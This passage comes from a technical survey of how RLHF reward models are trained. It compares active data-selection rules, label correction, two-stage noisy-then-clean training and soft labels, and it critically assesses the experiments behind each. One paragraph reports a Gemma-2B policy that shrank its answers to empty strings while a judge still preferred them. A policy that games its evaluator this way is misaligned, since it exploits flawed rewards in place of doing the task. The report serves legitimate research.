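RLTHF did better than full human labeling, but the experiment collected no new human labels. The team trained a reward model on all the labels that came with the datasets, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). They treated these corrected labels as the truth throughout.

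RLTHF thus revealed only 6–7% of the labels, but producing those labels required the full set of human labels. The correction also removed many of the cases where a person and a reward model would disagree. Xu and colleagues made the correction because errors in the original labels were mixed in with the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Real annotators would probably make many of their mistakes on those hard pairs, so the saving in practice could be smaller.

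The comparison with random labeling has a problem too. Per human label, RLTHF improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as random labeling did on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. But RLTHF also repeats the human labels and drops doubtful machine labels, and the description of the random baseline mentions neither step.

Finding the right pairs did almost nothing without those steps, which gave the corrections more weight and removed more of the errors around them. In an experiment that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five iterations of the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repetition and the margin, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% the team got with no human labels. The result on TL;DR was similar. To measure what selection contributes, the team would need to apply the same steps to the random baseline. This kind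 of control matters again in 2026 tests such as ActiveUltraFeedback.

Spreading the human labels over several rounds gave accuracy up to 4.2 points higher by the fourth iteration than using them all at once. Very small batches brought no clear further benefit.

### Filtered Reward Fine-Tuning: following the policy

As the policy trains during RLHF, its answers become less like those in the preference data, so the reward model has to score kinds of answers it has rarely seen. An older design, proposed in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024), periodically pauses the policy's training and adjusts the reward model to suit the current policy.

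During each pause, the frozen policy answers a set of prompts. An embedding network converts these answers and the stored preference pairs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that their similarity can be measured. The reward model then trains further on the pairs closest to the answers, and the policy resumes training with the updated reward model's scores. The frozen policy is used only to select data, not as a reference for a KL penalty on the reward model.

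The cycle can repeat, with a new filtered subset at each pause. Without new subsets, the reward model would stay fitted to an earlier version of the policy while the policy's answers kept changing.

Later work has the same aim but mostly no longer uses the filter. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives theoretical support for the idea that preference data closer to the policy's own answers can reduce the mismatch, but it gives no rule for how many labels to collect.

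*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) keeps all the old pairs and changes their weights. A pair counts for more when the reward model is retrained if the current policy is more likely than the original one to write its two answers. The method requires no new labels, but it needs the probabilities that the original policy gave to the stored answers, which rules out many public datasets.

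In their summarization experiments, this raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs and judged by a larger reward model. But the team also changed the policy's KL penalty, replacing the original reference policy with the most recent policy. In a single-run ablation, this change accounted for most of the improvement. Standard training reached 59.6%, the new reference alone 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% with one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% with two.

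The weighting was also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised each probability ratio to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating, so a pair that had become a million times more likely counted at most 1.4% more.

Other recent methods use the policy's new answers directly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, continue training a finished Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 3 billion parameters. They add a component that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. They label answers that score well above this average as good examples and those well below it as bad, and discard the rest. No person or outside model checks these labels.

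The experiment is useful here because it includes a frozen policy and a run of ordinary further training. The scores below are averages over six reward-model benchmarks, using the stronger of two policies.

| Training after the released model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| More training on a fixed set of public pairs | 76.4 |
| Answers from a frozen policy | 76.5 |
| Answers from a policy that keeps training | 77.3 |

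Answers from a frozen policy were hardly better than a fixed dataset. The moving policy added 0.8 points, but a weaker one added only 0.3. These small differences give only modest support to the idea that second-stage data should follow the policy.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal states into the reward model and update only a small added component and the scoring layer, because they consider retraining the whole reward model at every step to require too much computation. This raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points over the same reinforcement-learning method without the change.

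### One pool, three different choices

The three rules would choose very different data from the same pool. Suppose a reward model has already trained on the six invented pairs below. "Probability" is the ensemble's mean probability that the stored label is right, and "spread" is the standard deviation of that probability across the ensemble. "Gap" is the score difference that corresponds to the mean probability. "Similarity" is how closely each pair resembles the current policy's answers.

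| Pair | Stored label | Probability | Spread | Gap | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: simple arithmetic | Right | 0.99 | 0.002 | 4.6 | 0.35 |
| B: two equally good jokes | Arbitrary | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| C: unfamiliar tax question | Right | 0.30 | 0.200 | −0.8 | 0.30 |
| D: date of a battle | Wrong | 0.04 | 0.003 | −3.2 | 0.45 |
| E: long, false medical answer preferred | Wrong | 0.97 | 0.003 | 3.5 | 0.90 |
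| F: polite email | Right | 0.96 | 0.004 | 3.2 | 0.85 |

ActPRM's thresholds, applied to whole pairs instead of steps, would select B and C. Labeling C is worthwhile because it would teach the model about tax. Labeling B is a waste because people would disagree about the jokes however many were asked. Noisy pairs like B are selected because the model is uncertain about them, and more training doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

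The spread can distinguish B from C. The heads agree that B is a toss-up but disagree about C, which suggests there is something left to learn about C. Selecting by spread alone would skip B, but ActPRM accepts a pair that meets either condition, so it takes both B and C. Accepting pairs like B may matter less in mathematics, where a step is usually either right or wrong, than for jokes.

RLTHF would concentrate on D and C. With the elbow at a gap of 3, it would correctly reverse D's label automatically and send C to a person, who would confirm the existing label. Uncertainty selection misses D because the model is confident about it and ActPRM's rule has no stored label to compare with the model's prediction.

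RLTHF's automatic reversal can also introduce errors. If D's label had been right and the model wrong, the program would have replaced a correct label with an incorrect one without human review.

Filtered Reward Fine-Tuning would keep E and F because they are closest to the policy's outputs. Training on F would change the reward model little, because the model already ranks that pair correctly. Training on E would do harm, because its stored label is wrong and the rule doesn't check labels. The reward model would score the false medical answer even higher relative to the other one. The policy already produces similar answers, so it would soon be rewarded for them.

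E is the hardest case for the other two rules as well. The reward model is wrong, but its confident prediction matches the label, so the pair looks just like F. An ensemble may not help, because its heads share one language model and learn from the same labels. Skywork's retrieval would find the problem only if the human-checked set contained something similar.

A method that relies on the model's own judgment can make such errors worse. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version, training a reward model on pairs made from the answers it scored highest and lowest, and its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 69.2% to 67.7%. Training pushed the scores apart even when both answers were equally correct, and the team thinks this taught the model superficial differences. If people instead labeled two of the six pairs at random, they would have a one-in-three chance of seeing E, which ActPRM and RLTHF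 would never show them.

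## ActiveUltraFeedback and the random baseline: when active selection helps

Random selection takes almost no computation, and it can find examples that a reward model gets confidently wrong. An active rule has to beat it by enough to justify the extra computation. ActPRM did so by 3.3 points, but that was one rule, tested only on mathematics. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared nine selection rules on general prompts and evaluated both the reward models and the policies trained on the selected data.

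### How the pipeline works

ActiveUltraFeedback begins with a set of prompts and no preference pairs. It takes the prompts in batches of 64, and each batch goes through five steps:

1. Thirty language models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answer every prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 scoring heads, similar to ActPRM's but on a frozen language model, scores each answer. The mean serves as the quality estimate and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.
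3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers to each prompt.
4. A judge, Qwen3-235B, rates both answers from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one.
5. The heads train on the new pairs along with earlier ones, and the next batch begins.

The thirty answers to each prompt make 435 possible pairs, and the rule selects one of them to label. Since every prompt gets a labeled pair, the experiment tests how to choose which answers to compare. ActPRM's filter instead selects which problems to label.

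The ensemble only selects data. ActiveUltraFeedback then trains a new scalar reward model on the finished dataset, starting from Tulu 3, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter language model, and tests it on RewardBench 2. It also trains a separate policy from the same starting point with DPO. Neither model continues from the selector's weights, so the results give no evidence about the order of training.

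The selector adds new heads to a frozen language model, the 4-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already been trained on 26 million curated pairs. The label counts below exclude that earlier data.

### One choice among four answers

Suppose the ensemble has scored four answers to one prompt. These numbers are invented, and each range is the estimate plus or minus one standard deviation.

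| Answer | Estimated score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| B | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly compares two options and sees only which one wins.

- **InfoMax** picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Given the ranges, the probability that C beats D could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.96, a wider span than for any other pair, so InfoMax compares C with D.
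- **Double Thompson sampling (DTS)** draws a random score for each answer from within its range and takes the highest. It then draws again until a different answer comes out on top. This almost always gives A and B.
- **MaxMinLCB** takes the answer with the best worst-case odds against any rival, which is A. It then adds the rival that A is least certain to beat, which is B.

DTS and MaxMinLCB suit tasks where the goal is to find the best option and keep choosing it. Melikidze and colleagues designed two rules for a different purpose, based on the "delta learning hypothesis", an earlier proposal that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either one is.

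- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)** draws random scores and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. It would compare A with D about 61% of the time and A with C about 20%.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the largest gap that the ranges allow. A could be as high as 4.2 and C as low as −0.5, a gap of 4.7, while A and D could be at most 4.0 apart. It has no random step, so it always compares A with C.

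The other four rules don't use the ensemble. One picks two answers at random. The UltraFeedback rule, named after an existing dataset, has the judge rate four random answers and pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen pairs an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B and treats the larger model's answer as better, so it needs no judge.

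### Reward models and policies favor different rules

The next table gives results on about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Gains are in points over the starting model, which scored 29.0 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 50.6 on four policy benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The quality gap is the average difference between the judge's ratings of the preferred and rejected answers.

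| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Quality gap | Reward-model gain | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4 | 0.94 | 28.7 | 3.6 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
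| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 33.9 | 12.0 |

DeltaUCB produced the best reward model, while DeltaQwen produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. ActiveUltraFeedback repeated the comparison on three other prompt sets, and no selection rule produced both the best reward model and the best policy on any of them.

The quality gap explains much of the difference in policy results. Every rule with a gap below 1 gained less than 5 points, and every rule with a gap above 1.5 gained more than 11. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers but paired them with other excellent answers, which left DPO little contrast to learn from.

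Reward models don't follow this pattern. InfoMax had a small gap and slightly outscored random selection, while DeltaQwen had a larger gap and did badly. Melikidze and colleagues blame DeltaQwen's lack of variety. If the same two language models write every pair, a reward model can fit the labels by learning to recognize which of them wrote each answer, which helps little on a benchmark with answers from many sources.

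Reward models also needed more data than policies did. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, but a reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the complete original dataset. The paper's main claim, that active selection can match earlier methods with a sixth of the data, therefore holds for policies but not for reward models.

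### How firm the reward-model gain is

On the three other prompt sets, the advantage over random selection was smaller and less consistent. The table gives reward-model gains, and the last column shows gains from training on the prompts' original preference pairs.

| Prompts | Number | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB | Original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 29.5 |
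| Skywork | 80,000 | 22.3 | 25.6 | 26.2 | 37.7 |
| Both combined | 140,000 | 26.9 | 30.9 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| Tulu 3 | 272,000 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 38.3 | 29.7 |

The team counts a difference of at least 2 points on RewardBench 2 as significant. DeltaUCB exceeded that threshold on all four sets, though by only 0.3 points on the two largest. DRTS scored below random selection on the Tulu 3 prompts. On the Skywork prompts, the original pairs beat DeltaUCB by 11.5 points. Those pairs come from Skywork's earlier 80,000-pair collection, which was built for reward models, so careful curation helped far more here than any selection rule.

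Tuning also favored the active rules. ActiveUltraFeedback tried 12 combinations of selector settings for each active rule and kept the one that scored best on the same benchmarks it reports. Random selection has no such settings to tune. The paper also chose the settings separately for reward models and policies, so the two scores in one row of the main table can come from different datasets.

Reruns with five random seeds give more reason for caution. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the reward-model gain averaged 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 from the single run with random selection. DeltaUCB's 33.9 in the main table is about five standard deviations above its average in the reruns, which suggests that both the settings and the seed differed. The reruns may have used the settings tuned for policies.

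The policy results are much firmer. The two delta rules averaged gains of 11.4 and 10.1 points across the five seeds, more than double the 4.6 from random selection, and they beat it by at least 4.7 points on every prompt set. AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark, accounts for much of this, but without it DRTS still gained 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random selection. Random selection did better when two related training methods, IPO and SimPO, replaced DPO, though only on large datasets.

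These experiments strongly support choosing answers with a large quality gap when training a policy with DPO. For reward models, an advantage over random selection is plausible, but it is small enough that tuning and chance could explain much of it.

### Random selection in online preference optimization

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage, even for policies. It compared active and random selection in online DPO, using the same number of labels and training steps for each. In online DPO, the policy keeps writing new answers as it trains, a judge labels pairs of these answers, and the policy learns from the labels.

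Their active rule first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write. From the answers to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implied score. DPO treats the policy as its own reward model, and an answer's implied score depends on how much more likely the policy is to write it than the frozen reference policy is.

The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model built on DeBERTa to a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The main measure was how often the judge preferred the policy's answers after DPO to its answers before. The team ran every setting with three seeds, and the table shows the averages for the GPT-5 judges.

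| Policy and task | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

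Random selection did better than active selection in all six comparisons. It had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of policy, task and judge. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds compared with 9.

The team also tracked accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, because a policy can score well with a judge while getting worse. In one run, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from about 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty. The judge, a safety-focused reward model called Beaver-7B, still preferred them more than 70% of the time.

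Active selection sometimes prevented this kind of collapse. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness with Beaver-7B as the judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection and hardly changed with active selection. But on general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. With only three seeds, a single collapsed run can lower the average this much, so it is uncertain whether active selection protects against collapse.

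Oh and colleagues trained no reward models, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward-model training. InfoMax's results suggest that a pair that adds little to a policy's training might still correct a reward model. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active selection rule, on policies of up to 7 billion parameters.

### The case for labeling near-ties

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study reward models directly and recommend labeling pairs whose scores are still too close to determine which answer is better. This is nearly the opposite of the delta rules.

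Many earlier methods label the pairs with the widest uncertainty. Zhao and Jun point out that a wide range for the estimated gap between two answers is harmless if it falls entirely on one side of zero, because the winner is already clear. This is the case when a model estimates that one answer beats another by 2.0, give or take 1.5. If the estimate for another pair is 0.1, give or take 0.6, the range is narrower but includes zero, so the winner is still unknown. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the uncertainty and labels the pair with the highest result. The first pair scores −0.5 and the second 0.5, so the rule picks the second.

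They also describe a more elaborate algorithm that is guaranteed, with a probability the user sets in advance, to produce a model that picks the right winner for every pair in a fixed pool. The number of labels it needs depends on how difficult that pool is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. A pair is difficult if its true gap is small and labels on other pairs reveal little about it. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the labels needed.

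Zhao and Jun prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can reduce the main term in this count by more than a constant factor, which depends on the largest true gap in the pool.

In an example from the paper, there are 100 pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1, and labeling one pair gives no information about the others. A rule that chooses pairs by the width of the range spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs a number of labels proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. The greedy rule stops labeling the easy pairs once their winners are clear, so it needs a number proportional to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

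The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The true score must be a linear function of fixed features, no pair may be an exact tie, and the labels must follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry. The algorithm also collects repeated labels for the same pair and treats each one as independent. A language-model judge biased toward longer answers will probably make the same mistake every time, so more labels wouldn't correct it.

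Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule, which this guarantee doesn't cover, on real human preferences from HH-RLHF. They trained only a linear scoring layer on features from a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, adding labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule ranked held-out pairs more accurately than random selection and four other active rules.

They then had each reward model choose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts, and two stronger reward models scored the choices. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at each of three labeling budgets, although some confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

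This result supports active selection for reward models more directly than the DPO experiments do, and it is based on human labels and many repeated runs. But training a linear layer on frozen features is much simpler than training a whole language model, whose features change during training.

### What could reconcile the results

The pool of candidate answers probably explains part of the disagreement. ActiveUltraFeedback draws on models of very different sizes, so some answers are much better than others and a good selection rule can find many useful pairs. In online DPO, one policy writes every answer, and two random answers may be about as useful as any other two. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to answers from the 15 largest models, the resulting policies were much worse. Using only the five largest and five smallest models worked about as well as using all 30.

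But active selection can help without a varied pool. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also drew every answer from the policy in training, and its rule still beat random selection with three models and two datasets. The rule favors pairs that would change the policy in ways that earlier pairs have not. It was also far more selective, keeping 50 of 3,000 pairs in each round. The experiments included the type of gap-based rule that Oh and colleagues later tested, and it did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. A weak rule may therefore explain some of the negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

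The strength of the starting model affects how well early selection works. ActiveUltraFeedback's scoring heads began untrained, but they probably learned quickly because the frozen model beneath them had already learned to judge answers. In online DPO, the policy and its reference start out identical, so every implied score is zero and the gap rule has no basis for choosing until training makes the two models differ. The earliest choices are poorly informed in both cases, which is a reason to train a selector before relying on it.

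A strong policy, however, may leave less for selection to improve. Oh and colleagues favor this explanation, and Lin and colleagues report that selection methods tend to give more similar results with larger models.

Label noise affects near-ties most. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label favors the better answer 95% of the time when the true gap is 3, but only 52.5% of the time when it is 0.1. A reward model that already ranks large-gap pairs correctly learns little from their labels, even though they are reliable. It can learn more from near-ties, but only with enough labels on similar pairs for the errors to average out. Zhao and Jun used a simple model that could pool information across similar pairs. DTS and MaxMinLCB also chose close pairs, almost all of them between two strong answers, and their reward models did worse than those trained on random pairs.

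The choice of test set or judge can also change the result. Zhao and Jun's held-out pairs came from the same dataset as their training pairs, so near-ties were presumably as common in the test as in the training pool. Most RewardBench 2 items have one good answer and three bad ones, so training on pairs with larger quality gaps may raise scores there. Oh and colleagues found that active selection did better than random selection in all three harmlessness tests when Beaver-7B was the judge, and worse in all three when GPT-5-mini was.

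A judge with a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce good training labels, either. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 83.9 on RewardBench 2, while the judge in ActiveUltraFeedback scored 74.4. But in early experiments, policies trained on Skywork's labels were significantly worse, so Melikidze and colleagues kept the lower-scoring judge.

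## Command A: a large noisy set first, a small clean set second

A developer that already has a small set of clean labels can save it for last and begin with a much larger set of doubtful ones. The AI company Cohere trained a scalar reward model this way while building Command A, a language model for business use with 111 billion parameters. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) gives these settings for the two stages:

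| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | about 4 million, "lower quality" | about 350,000, high quality |
| Source of the labels | an ensemble of reward models | strength of human preference, ensembles of models, or fixed values |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The batch size is the number of examples used in each update, and the learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights.

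Cohere sorted the pairs partly by whether an ensemble's label agreed with the human annotation, and put pairs with conflicting labels into the first stage. Skywork's filter discards pairs that fail its agreement test, whereas Cohere still trains on its conflicting pairs, but early enough that later training can correct what the model learns from them.

The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and averaged 72.3% on RMB. Cohere uses it to train policies, evaluate them and filter data.

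### Why Cohere avoids a second pass

Cohere says it used two stages to avoid memorization. It found that its reward models suffered a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when they trained on the same data a second time.

A likely explanation is that on the first pass, when every pair is new, the model lowers its loss mainly by learning patterns that many pairs share. On the second pass, it can also do so by memorizing individual pairs. Wrong labels make this worse because they often fit no general pattern, so the model can learn them only by memorizing them.

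Repeating data doesn't always cause a collapse, since several of the best reward models in Malik and colleagues' comparison trained for two passes. Cohere gives no figures for the collapse, so it is hard to tell whether the noisy labels, the learning rate or something else in its set-up caused it.

The collapse is a reason to use each pair only once, but it doesn't explain why the noisy pairs come first, since a single shuffled run over all 4.35 million pairs would also avoid repetition. In a shuffled run, however, clean pairs would make up only 8% of the data, and the noisy pairs would keep counteracting them until the end of training. Training on the clean pairs last gives them the final influence on the model.

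Cohere does something similar when it trains language models. It ended Command A's pretraining with 50,000 steps that included carefully chosen data, while the learning rate fell from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁶.

In describing the reward model, the Command A report doesn't compare two-stage training with one-stage training. It also gives no score for the model after the first stage, or for a model trained only on the clean pairs. The benchmark results therefore show that the whole recipe produced a strong reward model, but not how much the order of the stages contributed.

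### What a soft label does

Cohere trains with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that accepts soft labels. A normal label says that one answer is better, while a soft label gives a probability *t* that it is better. If *p* is the model's own probability, calculated from the score difference *d* as before, the loss is:

loss = −*t* ln(*p*) − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *p*)

Suppose an ensemble gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The score difference is 0.8, so *p* is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.53. Because 0.69 is below the ensemble's 0.80, training pushes the scores further apart.

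Training stops widening the gap between the two scores when the difference reaches ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, where *p* equals 0.80. If the difference grows to 3, *p* is 0.95 and training narrows it. With a normal label, training would keep widening the gap forever, though more and more weakly.

For its most reliable "gold-standard" pairs, Cohere sets *t* to 0.999, which corresponds to a score difference of about 6.9. Gold-standard ties get 0.5, so training pushes the two scores towards equality. Ties are useful because the model learns from them which differences between answers don't matter.

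Soft labels also reduce the damage from doubtful pairs. If an ensemble gives a preference a 60% probability, the target difference is only 0.4. This works only if the ensemble's confidence is accurate, since a confident mistake still trains the model toward a large difference in the wrong direction.

### Limiting change without a reference policy

The second stage needs to correct the model without erasing what it learned from the 4 million earlier pairs. The usual KL penalty doesn't apply to a scalar reward model, so Cohere's recipe uses the training settings and the data to limit how much the model changes.

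The learning rate has the most direct effect. Its peak is 13 times lower in the second stage, but the batches are smaller, so one pass over the data takes about 21,900 updates, compared with 3,900 in the first stage. Multiplying the number of updates by the peak learning rate gives a rough ceiling on how far the weights can move, which is about 40% as high in the second stage as in the first.

By the same rough calculation, one clean pair has nearly five times as much influence as one noisy pair. The second stage can therefore make substantial corrections, even though its total effect is limited. These estimates assume that both stages count batches the same way and lower the learning rate on similar schedules. Cohere packs several pairs into one training sample, so each stage may make fewer updates than estimated.

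Using each pair only once further limits how much the model changes, because it has less opportunity to fit the quirks of individual pairs. Cohere specifies a single pass only for the first stage, but its warning about repeated data applies equally to the second. Clean labels also help, because mislabeled pairs produce large losses and would direct more of the second stage's limited updates towards unlearning correct judgments.

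None of this corrects the model when its outputs drift, as a KL penalty would. A low learning rate only slows the movement of the weights, so training for twice as long could move them twice as far. It also applies equally to harmless changes in the weights and to changes that reverse thousands of rankings.

### Where the order came from

Anthropic tested a similar order in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The researchers added a stage called preference-model pretraining between ordinary language-model training and training on a small set of preferences. They hoped to reduce the number of expensive human labels that a reward model needs.

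The pretraining data came from about 8.3 million public pairs that needed no hired annotators. On Stack Exchange and Reddit, users' votes determined which answer or comment was better. On Wikipedia, the restored version of a section counted as better than the version with suspected vandalism.

The learning rate was a tenth of the language model's original rate in the first stage and a hundredth in the second, and the batch size fell from 512 pairs to 32. Cohere also lowered both settings in the second stage.

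The extra stage helped most when preference data was scarce. With 500 pairs for the final task, it significantly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. These results are averages over summarization, sentence completion and ethical judgments. The models without the extra stage trained on millions fewer pairs, so the comparison shows the value of the added data, not of the order of training.

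Askell and colleagues also found that a large first stage can do harm. When they pretrained a model only on the preference loss, it learned faster from the first few task pairs but eventually did worse than a model with no preference pretraining. They suspected that it had picked up shortcuts such as length. Training the model both to rank the pair and to write the better answer solved the problem, but training it only to write the better answer made little difference.

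The other danger is that the first stage teaches the wrong ranking. In one experiment, the team gave 676 invented symbols a random order, trained models on scrambled versions of that order, and then trained them on the correct one. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, the models learned the correct order more slowly than a model that had skipped the first stage.

With real data, the team reduced this problem by replacing relative rankings with simpler judgments that one text was good and the other bad. The change improved later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 task pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Relabeling the noisy pairs, as Cohere did, may help in a similar way, since it should bring the first stage's preferences closer to those of the second.

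Anthropic kept the order for its later assistant. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used the same two relative learning rates and made only one pass in each phase to reduce overfitting. The earlier work did not always stop at one pass, since four passes over the ethics data had improved results.

In its *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company 01.AI credits this work for its own two-stage design. The company trained its reward model first on public preference data and then on human annotations, with the Bradley–Terry loss in both stages. To choose the public data, it trained a separate reward model on each dataset and kept the datasets whose models did well on internal tests.

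For the second stage, people rated answers on several qualities, which for code included correctness and style. 01.AI paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and dropped pairs whose scores were too close, whereas Cohere keeps reliable ties and labels them 0.5. In its account of the reward model, 01.AI doesn't report the sizes of the two sets or an ablation, so this is another example of the same training order but not evidence that the order works better.

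### First stages that need no preference labels

Two designs from 2025 go further and use no preference labels in the first stage. Both teams also trained a reward model without that stage.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, which first learns to tell whether two answers came from the same language model. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers from one model and a third from another. The reward model learns to give a higher score to the two answers from the same model. Nobody has to judge which answer is better, so a program can produce as many examples as the available computing power allows.

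In the second stage, people rank three answers to a prompt. The best becomes a reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst answer is. The finished model therefore needs a good reference answer whenever it scores a new answer, so using it takes more resources.

The team trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct as a policy against several versions of the reward model. The policy averaged 56.49 on 20 benchmarks before this training and reached the following averages afterwards:

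| Training of the reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Second stage only | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Second stage only, without reference answers | 57.60 | 59.73 |

The label-free stage accounted for about half of the policy's improvement with the smaller reward model and about a third with the larger one, but the versions without it remained competitive on tests of human preference. If Dou and colleagues had measured only preference accuracy, they would have missed much of the benefit.

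The other design, GRAM, is a generative reward model that reads two answers and replies with "A" or "B", without writing an assessment. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained it to write both answers given only the prompt, then trained it at half the learning rate to predict which answer people preferred. Each stage made one pass over its data. The data came from a public collection with preference labels, but the team ignored the labels in the first stage to imitate unlabeled data.

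The second stage uses label smoothing, which assigns the preferred answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty of 0.1 times the score difference to the Bradley–Terry loss. It is also equivalent to giving every pair a soft label of 0.9 in Cohere's formula, so the loss on each pair is lowest at a score difference of about 2.2. Cohere's labels can vary between pairs to distinguish a clear preference from a slight one.

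Removing GRAM's first stage lowered its RewardBench score by 3.9 points. The effect was much larger when the team adapted the model to judging summaries with only 5,000 labeled pairs:

| First-stage data | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, no summaries | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

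Even unrelated text helped, but text from the target task helped much more. The model with no first stage did little better than guessing, so 5,000 labels were evidently too few to teach this task from scratch.

GRAM also produced better policies. After reinforcement learning with GRAM as the reward model, a Llama-3.1-8B policy won 12.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 8.8% when the reward model was a generative one that used label smoothing but had no first stage. Together with POLAR's results, this is the best evidence here that a large first stage can improve the policies trained with a reward model.

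But both ablations remove the first stage entirely, so the ablated models also get less training. A fairer control would use the same computation for a single run that mixes the two tasks. The closest comparison in the GRAM experiments trained a scalar reward model to rank and write answers at the same time. Adding the writing task raised an 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 74.1 to 77.4, but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 72.8 to 71.2. Mixing the tasks can apparently provide some of the benefit without a separate stage, but not reliably.

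### Choosing which set comes first

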